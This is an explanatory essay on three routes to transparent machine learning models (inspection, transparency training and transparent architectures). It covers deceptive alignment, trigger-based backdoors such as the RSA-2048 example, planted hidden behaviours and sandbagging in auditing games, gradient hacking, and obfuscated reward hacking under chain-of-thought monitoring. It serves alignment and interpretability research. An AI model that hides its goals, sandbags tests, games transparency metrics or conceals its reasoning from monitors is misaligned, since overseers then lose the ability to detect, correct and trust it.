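# The transparency trichotomy: inspecting models, training them to be transparent, and designing transparent architectures

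## What are the three routes to a transparent model, and why were they proposed?

The transparency trichotomy is a list of three ways people might come to understand what a trained machine learning model is doing. They can examine the model after training, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or choose, before training, a structure that is easy to understand whatever the model learns. Evan Hubinger listed these methods in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), as part of an argument about AI safety, and Mark Xu assessed each one in *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021). Both posts appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

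### Why trained models are hard to understand

Programmers write each line of an ordinary program, usually for a reason. With a neural network, engineers design only the general form, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for. Training starts with random weights. A loss function scores the network's outputs on a batch of examples, and gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve the score. It then shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and the process repeats many times on fresh examples.

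*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes machine learning in three steps (define a broad space of possible policies, set up a procedure that scores them, and search for one that scores well) and calls it "a very unusual design procedure". The essay *Search versus design* (2020) contrasts search, which produces a system without a story about how it works, with ordinary engineering, where people build the story along with the system and can use it to decide how far to trust the system.

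The missing story matters because the score measures only what the network does on the training examples. Many internal procedures can earn the same score there but behave differently on other inputs. Hubinger was most concerned with the case in which the procedure is a kind of search, where the trained model compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he wrote with four colleagues, introduced the term mesa-optimizer for such a model. Gradient descent keeps whatever goal happens to produce good scores, rather than setting the goal directly.

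A model might learn to plan routes through mazes where the exit is always green. During training, reaching the exit and reaching the green object earn the same score. In a maze with a green chair and a red exit, the model may plan an excellent route to the chair. Hubinger describes this type of failure as capability generalizing without the objective generalizing. The model still plans well in the new setting, but toward the wrong goal. Inner alignment is the problem of making the goal a model pursues match the objective its training rewarded.

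Deceptive alignment is a worse version of the same mismatch. The model has its own goal, and it understands that it is in training and that gradient descent will alter it if it scores badly. Its best way to keep that goal intact is to behave well until training stops. *Introduction to inaccessible information* (2021) points out that such a model would also have a motive to obscure its own workings and to give false but convincing explanations of its outputs. In 2019 this worry was theoretical. Hubinger said it was complicated to explain why training would ever produce such a model, and asked for more experimental evidence on inner alignment generally.

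### Why testing may not be enough

The natural response is to reward good behavior in training and then test for it. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but it gives only a weak guarantee. A small calculation in his post shows this even without any deception by the model.

Suppose a model misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step, and has come through *n* steps of training without a lapse. If all values of that probability were equally plausible at the outset, the chance of at least one lapse during the next *m* steps of use is

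m / (n + m + 1).

After a million steps without a lapse, the chance of a lapse is about 1 percent over the next ten thousand steps and about 50 percent over the next million. A clean record is therefore reassuring only if deployment is much shorter than training, which developers seldom intend. The risk of serious harm is much lower if it takes several lapses rather than one. These estimates assume that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as inputs in training.

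A deceptive model would look for evidence that they do not. Hubinger takes his example from Paul Christiano, who mentored the work. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, published as part of a contest to see whether anyone could find them. When Hubinger wrote, nobody had. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless its input contains the two factors. Its testers can't trigger the bad behavior, because they would have to find the factors themselves to write that input. The model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048, which is far easier. Someone will probably publish the factors one day, so the trigger is likely to appear eventually, after the model has been in use for years.

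The example is contrived, but it represents a large class of triggers that are easier to recognize than to produce. More testing does not help against a trigger that testers cannot produce. The date is a more ordinary example. A model that has read a lot of web text may have a fair idea of when its training data end, and could treat any later date as a sign that training is over.

### Relaxed adversarial training, step by step

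Adversarial training usually uses a second system to search for inputs on which the model does badly, then trains the model on those inputs. This fails when the model does badly only on inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, because the second system cannot factor the number either. Christiano proposed relaxing the search so that the second system can describe a dangerous input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to produce it. *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) says the ordinary method searches for inputs that generate a large loss, while the relaxed one searches for distributions of inputs or other more general descriptions. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Mathematically, it is a predicate, a test that any real input either passes or fails.

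The scheme needs a notion of bad behavior that is clear enough to train on. Christiano uses the term "acceptable" and sets two requirements for it. A model that always behaves acceptably and scores well on average should satisfy its makers, and requiring acceptable behavior at all times should not make a hard task much harder. Under this definition, making an honest mistake or doing nothing of interest is acceptable, but deceiving the operators would not be.

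It also needs an overseer more capable than the model it judges. Hubinger gets one by amplification, which in its simplest form means putting a question to a human who can consult the model while working out the answer. One round of training then runs as follows. The amplified model, acting as adversary, receives the question of which situation would make the plain model most likely to do something unacceptable, and replies with a description, α. The amplified model, now acting as overseer, estimates how probable it is that an input fitting α will occur in deployment, and how probable it is that the model would act unacceptably if one did. The penalty is the product of the two estimates:

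penalty = P(α occurs) × P(unacceptable behavior, given α).

With made-up numbers, if the overseer assigns a 10% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in some input, and a 50% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.05. Gradient descent then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty along with its ordinary loss.

The first factor is Hubinger's refinement of Christiano's version, which needed a rule to exclude descriptions that would condemn a model by definition, such as "any input that would make this model want to kill everyone". Weighting each situation by its likelihood makes such a rule less necessary, because a sensible overseer gives far-fetched situations very little weight.

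Using a model to oversee itself is circular, because an overseer built from an untrustworthy model may be untrustworthy too. Hubinger replies that the procedure only has to work for models that training could actually pass through, not for every conceivable model. People could build the overseer from an earlier version of the model that they already trust. If the overseer found a fault, it could search the saved versions for the point where the fault entered, and training could restart from just before then.

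### Where transparency comes in

The scheme depends on the second part of the penalty. Nobody can estimate it by experiment, because nobody can write an input that contains the factors and observe how the model responds. The overseer has to work out what the model would do from knowledge of how it works.

An overseer without that knowledge is unsure whether the model is acceptable. Hubinger counts this as an advantage when the model is bad, because the overseer can penalize it without proving that it is bad. But the penalty on a good model falls only once the overseer becomes confident that the model is acceptable. The proposal therefore requires that some model exist that is competitive, is safe, and can be *seen* to be safe. Hubinger regards this as the most critical condition. He thinks the proposal mostly works if some method can make models that transparent while keeping them competitive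 enough, and that it has "little chance of working" if none can.

He is fairly specific about what the overseer would need to learn:

- what the model knows about the world, including knowledge that it uses but does not express;
- which factors most affect its decisions;
- how it would behave in situations that no one can stage;
- what its search is aiming at, if it is running one.

This is a demanding list. It asks the overseer to know more about the model's workings than the model does.

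Hubinger then names three ways of making a model transparent. *Transparency via inspection* means using tools to examine the trained model. The standard example is the "circuits" work of Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced what individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. *Transparency via training* means giving the model an incentive during training to be as transparent as possible. Tree regularization, which pushes a network toward behavior that a small decision tree could imitate, is an early attempt at something like it. *Transparency via architecture* means structuring the model to be inherently easier to understand. Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions is an example. Hubinger did not know which route would be most fruitful and thought some combination of all three was probably necessary.

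One of his two sketches shows how the three routes might fit together. He conjectures that the most competitive models will be the ones that carry out a coherent process of optimization. Such a model should divide into a world model (what it takes to be true), an optimization procedure (how it searches for plans) and an objective (what makes one plan better than another). The designers first choose an architecture with a separate compartment for each part. But a compartment labeled "world model" may end up containing something else, or some of the world model may end up in another compartment. So inspection checks that each part is in the compartment labeled for it, and training rewards the model for being as transparent as possible by the standards of that inspection.

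If all this worked, the overseer would have much less to check. It could read the objective directly and judge whether it was the right one. It would only need to confirm that the other two compartments were value-neutral, meaning that they did not favor one set of goals over another, just as a neutral map serves all travelers equally well.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, guessed that there are many ways to think well that do not divide neatly into world model, search and objective. He was happy to see people study the tidy case for insight but worried about treating it as a plan. Hubinger answered that the decomposition was a minor part of the post. That is fair, since his other sketch has no objective. It would train a purely predictive world model and use inspection to confirm that no optimizer had developed inside it. Another commenter objected to that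 sketch too. To predict a technology company's share price on the day of a product launch, a sufficiently good predictor might have to work out whether the engineers could have solved some technical problem, and it is hard to see how it would do so without searching for the solution itself.

### Xu's assessment, and who deserves credit for what

Hubinger had set out the three routes in a few lines. In a post published on 28 March 2021, Xu considered how far each could help to align powerful systems, and judged them by three criteria.

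*Scalability* is how easily a method handles more parameters, data, computing power and training steps. A technique that needs a person to inspect every neuron scales badly unless someone can automate the inspection. *Gameability* is the extent to which optimizing against a tool makes the tool less valuable. This pressure can come from gradient descent or from a deceptive model that is trying to pass inspection. If looking transparent lowers the loss, gradient descent will exploit any gap between looking transparent and being transparent. *Quality* is the level and type of understanding the method gives: how small a part of the model it can resolve, and how precise the resulting predictions are. Xu lists reliance on human judgment as a factor in all three. Human judgment is slow and expensive, can be fooled, and affects how much people learn about the model.

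Xu told a commenter that the post made roughly no progress on the hard problem of transparency, and offered it as a possibly useful framing and something people could link to.

Xu's first sentence credits the division to "Evan", meaning Hubinger. The name is probably Hubinger's as well. The 2019 post gives the list without a title, but Hubinger refers to "my transparency trichotomy" in a comment on *Search versus design*, which was out by August 2020. The comment may be much later than the essay, so it doesn't quite settle who used the phrase first. In it, Hubinger points out that one route can lead to another, since using an inspection tool's output as a training objective turns inspection transparency into training transparency. The analysis by scalability, gameability and quality is Xu's.

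Several later posts used this division. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, written under Hubinger's guidance, links to Xu's assessment when discussing how to find out what a model knows but does not reveal. The most substantial successor is Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). It keeps the distinction between inspection and training and adds two more, between best-case and worst-case transparency and between deceptive and non-deceptive models. It uses these distinctions to define eight levels of increasing difficulty.

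## Can inspecting a trained model rule out bad behaviour?

Inspection starts once training is over and the weights are fixed. Xu's *Transparency Trichotomy* uses the circuits researchers' study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as its typical case. The network's first layer has 64 features, each of which scans the picture for one small pattern. The researchers examined all 64 and judged 28 to be Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark bands at a particular angle. It responds strongly where the picture has an edge at that angle, and weakly where the picture is plain or the edge runs another way. Image networks usually learn such filters in their first layer, and some cells in the brain's visual cortex respond similarly, so the researchers could recognise them.

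### The cost of looking

People still had to do the inspecting. The same researchers went on to sort the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families, and they gave some of those neurons only a few minutes' attention. Xu rated inspection poorly on scalability because it takes this kind of labor, but hoped that software might eventually do most of it and leave people the edge cases. Filan and colleagues also found some evidence that networks are surprisingly modular once researchers prune their less important weights, which might make large networks easier to inspect.

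Much of that automation now exists. It began with a better unit to inspect than the single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things. This happens because a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of features from a larger set, with only a few active at a time. People often find these features easier to interpret than neurons. Gorton (2024) returned to the early layers of InceptionV1 with this method, using sets two to eight times as large as the layers, so there are more features to label than there were neurons. For language models the number can run into the millions, too many for people to label, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline in which language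 models write and evaluate the explanations.

Some newer tools don't use a catalog of features. *LatentQA* trains one language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's plainer account of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

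In Xu's view, inspection is about as gameable as human judgment when a person makes every call. Xu worried that tools that scale easily, like this one, are more likely to measure a proxy for understanding, which is easier to game. Reconstruction accuracy is such a proxy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, although the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

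A flawed proxy matters most when something exploits the flaw. Xu thought a deceptively aligned model was the most likely to do this when inspection happens after training. If the model isn't deceptive, even an imperfect tool can provide an independent check, for instance by confirming that an image classifier relies on the animal rather than the grass behind it. Xu suggested removing information from the training data that would help a model deceive its inspectors. Garrabrant and Kumar had proposed an extreme version, in which developers avoid having AI systems model humans at all, perhaps by training them only on science and engineering. In 2022, Hubinger was doubtful about how far such filtering could go with language models, because developers might keep out the details of particular tools but would find it very hard to hide that interpretability tools exist.

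Xu left it to experiment to determine how well people can understand a model by inspecting it. The answer depends on how obscure the model's workings are, how hard people look, and how much the tools reveal for that effort.

### What would count as understanding?

The main objection in the comments was that these criteria miss the point. The commenter argued that nobody knows what "understanding a model" means clearly enough to optimize for it with confidence. People can notice that some low-level features act as filters, which is a valuable clue, but they probably couldn't tell if the network had combined those filters into a search algorithm. They can't recognize an understanding that would rule out bad behavior because they don't know what it would consist of.

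The commenter argued that the other two routes run into the same ignorance, and that "under the hood, it's all the same problem." Training a model to be understandable requires a measure of understandability good enough to exclude bad behavior. In the commenter's view, tree regularization is the wrong measure and nobody knows the right one. Designing a transparent architecture requires knowing which structural features matter, and the commenter had no idea whether it helps, for example, if a network's neurons fall into neat clusters.

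The reply accepts most of this, including that the underlying problem is more or less the same, but argues that how people plan to turn a theory of understanding into an understandable model determines what type of understanding they should look for. That seems right, though it is a modest claim. A person inspecting a finished model can use a judgment that takes a week and a good deal of tacit skill, whereas gradient descent needs a number it can recompute at every step. Neither requirement determines what the judgment or the number has to be about.

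### One part or the whole model

Hubinger's 2022 distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency partly answers the question of whether inspection can rule out bad behaviour. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model and understanding it. One such piece is an induction head, a small component of language models that continues repeated patterns. If a text has already contained "Ada Lovelace", an induction head helps to predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Worst-case transparency means knowing whether a property holds anywhere in the model, such as whether any part of it searches for ways to mislead its operators.

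The difference is one of logical form. Write D(c) for "c is dangerous", where c is some part of the model or some combination of parts. A best-case result establishes that D(c) is false for one chosen c. Safety requires

for every c, D(c) is false.

The 28 Gabor filters are 28 best-case results. Such results can't establish the second statement until they cover the whole network, and even understanding every part separately might not be enough. Hubinger grants that deception could remain in parts that nobody has understood, or in the interactions between parts that people do understand, which is the commenter's point about filters and search. His distinction therefore explains what form the required understanding must take, but it doesn't define D. He includes properties that people can recognize only when they see them, such as deceptive alignment.

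A deceptive model makes the worst case harder because it has a reason to avoid being found out. Hubinger thinks it could avoid detection without knowing how the weights encode its thoughts. It could think about deception very rarely, or commit itself to behaving well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. He compares this to beating a lie detector, and guesses that people could learn to think in ways that would fool any detector built with current neuroscience, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. The comparison is inexact because researchers can read every neuron in a model, which they can't do with a brain, but a model may also have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

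This problem also affects tools that work only on honest models. Someone who gets a clean result from such a tool still has to establish by other means that the model is honest. Hubinger suggests looking for something that deception requires and that is easier to check, such as planning far ahead. A model that can't plan that far can't scheme to survive training. But the check fails if deception can arise another way, and Hubinger notes that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

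### Auditing models with planted faults

Hubinger recommended auditing games as practice for the worst case. One group plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 56 such models. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety, or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The set includes every combination of behavior, type of training data and method of discouraging confession.

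The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in every condition except the chat-only baseline it had one other tool. A run succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without inspecting the target's internals. This tool had a helper model write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text instead of answering as an assistant.

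White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by three or four percentage points. One tool, which pushed the model's activity in a direction meant to represent honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

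Inspection did help in some cases. Using chat alone, the agent exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found and followed up on features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the agent, after seeing them, asked generic questions about coding. The commenter's objection applies almost exactly here, because the tool had found a relevant part and the agent still didn't understand what the model was doing with it.

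This test was easier than the worst case, because the agent knew that someone had planted a behavior and never had to conclude that a model had none. It still missed the behavior in nearly four out of five runs on the hardest group of targets, averaged across the tools, so finding nothing there would be very weak evidence that a model has no such behavior. Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of the network. Better tools may improve detection rates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents given their written descriptions beat the baselines on an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data.

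*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) came closer to the real problem by including harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two performed below their true ability unless a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and the other three were harmless. The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits that might attract suspicion, and made the third by padding a copy of a small model with layers that do nothing, so that it seemed larger. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a score, here for deception, from a weighted sum of a model's activations.

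The blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. The probes did better than the transcripts, and the team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on the probes more. But the probes raised false alarms over harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the team had no good way to know when to trust them. These failures occurred even though the rules barred the red team from training its models against such detectors.

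The blue team then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Later analysis suggests that the team would have caught the other sandbagger with enough time to try this on the right task. One blue team and so few models are not enough to estimate an error rate, but the game shows that competent people with full access to the weights can fail both to clear innocent models and to catch sandbaggers.

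### Can anyone check a deception detector?

In both experiments the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the faults. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such faults resemble the fault they most want to detect, strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector for strategic deception requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that nobody yet has enough of them.

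A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner. It may have a theory about what the owner will believe, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably following a reflex rather than reasoning about what Alice will believe. Smith and colleagues think the same is likely of some earlier models from the UK institute, which underperformed unless they received a password. If so, how well a probe detects such models may not show how well it would detect a schemer.

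Role-play also makes it hard to label responses as honest or deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but in the style of a novel, describing its posture and steady gaze. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety or machine learning researcher. If a model takes the exchange for fiction, it is hard to say that it is deceiving anyone.

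Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to get it to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. A researcher who labeled "I am Qwen" as a lie might be training a lie detector on a sincere false belief.

They consider several ways around these problems and find none sufficient. Current models often write down their intention to deceive in their reasoning, which gives researchers reliable labels. But researchers who rely on those labels have to count any unwritten deception as honest, so they can't test whether a detector would catch it. Researchers can also implant a known belief by training the model further, but they then have to establish whether the model really holds it. Studying agents that take actions is more promising because a model's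 actions can contradict its words, although real episodes usually have several plausible explanations.

Good labels wouldn't guarantee success either. A probe works only if different instances of deception have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. A chess program may play them often without having a component for them, because a general search finds each one separately. If deception works like that in some future model, inspectors could examine every feature, find none for deception, and wrongly conclude that the model isn't deceptive. Smith and colleagues don't think detection is hopeless, but they argue that nobody can tell from today's examples whether a detector works.

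### Inspection in use

Developers have started to rely on these tools anyway, mostly to find information missing from a model's output. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without mentioning it. They corroborated these cases with independent methods. These best-case results are useful because they reveal a weakness in behavioral testing that such testing alone would have missed.

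*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behavior, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. The figure also excludes any awareness the tools missed.

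Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to a worst-case conclusion. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment of which the company is unaware is "very unlikely" in its models. One of its four supporting arguments is an assessment of the models themselves. The others rest on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, and the particular training processes used. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which would include a model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048, the report argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find than Anthropic expects. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change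 to how models had behaved in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

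## Can a model be trained to be transparent without gaming the measure?

Inspectors have to work with whatever model training produces. Training transparency tries to get a more understandable model in the first place, by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × transparency penalty.

The penalty is a number that rises as the model becomes harder to understand, and λ sets how much accuracy the designers will give up to lower it. With λ at zero, the network trains as usual. If λ is very large, gradient descent will produce a network that is simple but useless.

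Training for transparency may work because a large network can usually solve a task in many ways that score about equally well. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, hope to steer training toward solutions that people can also follow. In *Transparency Trichotomy*, Xu thinks this approach scales well, provided the penalty doesn't depend on the model being a particular size, and expects most of the transparency of large models to come from it. Xu is less hopeful about the quality of that transparency. Gradient descent needs a hand-designed penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, so the penalty will probably be simple. It may show whether a model has some specific property without helping much to predict what the model will do.

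### Tree regularization

Mike Wu and colleagues introduced the standard example, tree regularization, in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A person can work through a small one by hand, which nobody can do with a sizeable neural network. The method therefore penalizes a network more when imitating it takes a larger tree.

To calculate the penalty, the researchers run the network on a set of examples and round each prediction to yes or no. They fit a decision tree to these rounded predictions instead of the true labels, so the tree imitates the network. Then they count how many decision nodes each example passes through in the tree and take the average, which they call the average path length.

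Here is a constructed example. Suppose a network predicts which hospital patients will need a ventilator. The tree that imitates it settles half the cases with one question about blood oxygen. Another quarter take a second question, and the last quarter take a third. The average path length is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75.

If λ is 0.1, this adds 0.175 to the loss. A network that a one-question tree could imitate would add only 0.1, so training favors that network unless its prediction error is more than 0.075 higher.

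Gradient descent can't use the path length directly. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes its shape abruptly, so there is no slope to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network that takes all the weights of the first as input and estimates the path length. They train it on the main network's recent weights and some random ones, and use the slope of its estimate to train the main network. The training signal is then an estimate of the size of a tree that imitates the network, which is quite different from what anyone would mean by understanding the network.

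On tasks such as predicting the course of sepsis or the outcome of HIV treatment, the regularized networks usually predicted better than stand-alone trees of similar complexity. An intensive-care specialist thought the ventilator tree was sensible because its questions were all about breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital oddly gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of dying and some with organ failure a low one, which led the researchers to suspect that the data were missing something.

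The method nearly doubles training time only in the passes through the data that retrain the second network, about one in 25. Averaged over all passes in a speech-recognition task, it added about 4%. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post that explains the method, mistakenly applies the near-doubling to training as a whole and calls it a crucial flaw.

### What the tree leaves out

The more serious problem is that the tree and the network sometimes disagree. *Beyond Sparsity* reports that they gave the same answer on about 85–90% of test examples, ranging from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% on several other tasks. The penalty counts only the tree's questions, so it doesn't reflect these disagreements. In the ventilator example, the network could disagree with the tree on 120 of 1,000 patients, and the average path length would still be 1.75.

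The measure is especially likely to miss rare behavior. In the sepsis and HIV experiments, every endpoint of the tree had to cover at least 1,000 training examples. If a network behaved oddly on only fifty, the tree could not give them their own branch, and the odd behavior would probably not increase the network's penalty. Behavior triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048 would not lengthen the tree either, because nobody knows those factors and no training example would contain them.

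Alex Flint, in the essay on search and design, found the method disappointing for two reasons. The penalty makes the network's outputs resemble a tree's, but not its internal workings, so the tree gives no real insight into how the network reaches its answers. And the tree can't explain the 10–15% of cases where the two disagree, which are the cases people would most like to understand. Xu accepts this and says that tree regularization does not increase interpretability.

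That criticism is a little harsh, since the method gave doctors a usable rough description of a network's behavior. But Flint's first objection seems decisive for ruling out deception, because an honest model and a deceptive one that give the same answers on the training examples get the same tree and the same penalty.

Commenters on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree is good enough to explain it. Part of the answer is that trees trained alone did worse in the experiments. One commenter doubted that the approach could extend to a task like image classification, where any accurate tree would be too large to follow. Wu and colleagues later proposed fitting a separate small tree to each of several regions, such as surgical patients and everyone else. This lets the network be more complicated overall, but each tree still describes only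 outputs. The post instead suggests that a penalty could be designed to make the network easier to look inside, without supplying a simpler algorithm to replace it.

### Turning inspection into a training signal

Hubinger makes a similar point in his reply to Flint. If an inspection tool's output becomes a training objective, as in relaxed adversarial training, training pushes the model to become something the tool can explain.

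Xu suggests two ways to turn an inspector's judgment into a training signal. In the first, people could inspect many networks, or parts of networks, and record their verdicts. A separate model would learn to predict those verdicts, and its predictions would serve as the signal, much as developers already train chatbots on human preferences. The second is recursive oversight, in which an amplified overseer like Hubinger's applies inspection tools throughout training. If the overseer includes a model of a human inspector, nobody has to write a formula for transparency. Xu concedes that the inspection tools are probably very gameable, so this plan relies on repeated rounds of oversight to improve them.

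In the discussion below the essay, Flint raised a difficulty for any such scheme. A process that searches for a system and an explanation together has no way to test whether the explanation is true, so it can only select explanations that score well.

### Who does the gaming?

Xu uses the term "outer-loop optimization" for the pressure that training puts on a transparency metric. Any metric people can write down is likely to be imperfect, so optimizing it tends to make it stop tracking what it was meant to measure (Goodhart's law), even if nothing in the process intends this. Xu thought this pressure was fairly weak, and that designers could weaken it further by choosing a metric that is easy to satisfy, such as one that checks for a broad property.

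Inner-loop optimization comes from the model itself, if the model is a mesa-optimizer. A deceptively aligned model might try to protect its goal by gradient hacking, which means behaving during training in a way that influences how gradient descent changes it. If it could arrange to perform well while its goal stayed intact and badly whenever the goal shifted, training would tend to leave the goal unchanged. Hubinger compares this to eating candy to reward yourself for doing your homework. A model that could do this to a transparency metric would keep its score high while becoming less transparent.

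Xu expects inner-loop pressure, which comes from the model itself, to be stronger than pressure from gradient descent, but gives little argument for this and adds that nobody knows how hard it would be for a model to apply such pressure to the metric at all. In a 2022 post, Hubinger guesses that gradient descent is easier to guard against. It is a simple process that moves in small local steps, which researchers might learn to understand one at a time, whereas a deceptive model could plan and be at least as intelligent as a person. Against this, gradient descent has more direct access to the model's internals than the model does, and training generally uses far more computing power than running the model afterwards. These advantages of gradient descent hold for any model. Hubinger's main reason, the model's intelligence and ability to plan, depends on how capable the model is, so his guess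 looks better for future systems than for present ones.

He uses the term *robust-to-training transparency* for tools that withstand this pressure. Suppose a tool finds that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty for that finding. If the tool is robust to training, the resulting model doesn't care about gold coins. If it isn't, the model may still care about them without the tool detecting it. Robustness to training is a stronger requirement than training a model to be transparent, which requires only that the tools work on the finished model. With robust tools, developers could also use training to choose what the tools would find.

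In 2022 Hubinger described progress on this problem as "essentially nonexistent". He thought the best defense would be to understand each change as gradient descent makes it, because people could then see whether the change improved the model or exploited a flaw in the transparency tool. In the meantime, he suggested that researchers train on some transparency metrics and study what goes wrong.

### Training on written reasoning

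Several groups have since tested this, one or two unintentionally. Their experiments mainly examine outer-loop pressure, because none set out to train a model that was protecting its own goal.

The most accessible signal is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring this text can catch misbehavior far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues used such monitoring in training. A monitor read the model's reasoning and penalized any sign of a plan for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor,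 and the researchers observed what they called obfuscated reward hacking.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, such as passing a set of software tests, and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning, such as the monitor's penalty. In Baker's experiment, the output part still rewarded hacking while the reasoning part penalized writing about it, so a model could do well on both by hacking without mentioning it. The framework also assumes that language models start out with a strong tendency to write down the critical steps of a hard problem, so such training destroys something useful that developers already had.

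Developers can also grade a model's reasoning by mistake. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a report from OpenAI, describes incidents in which this happened to some of the company's models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure would cause a loss, and still aims to avoid grading reasoning at all. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incidents would otherwise have caused. Some grading of reasoning therefore seems tolerable, but nobody has established how much.

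Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehavior look accidental, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers use the affected models to start their training. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on reading chains of thought.

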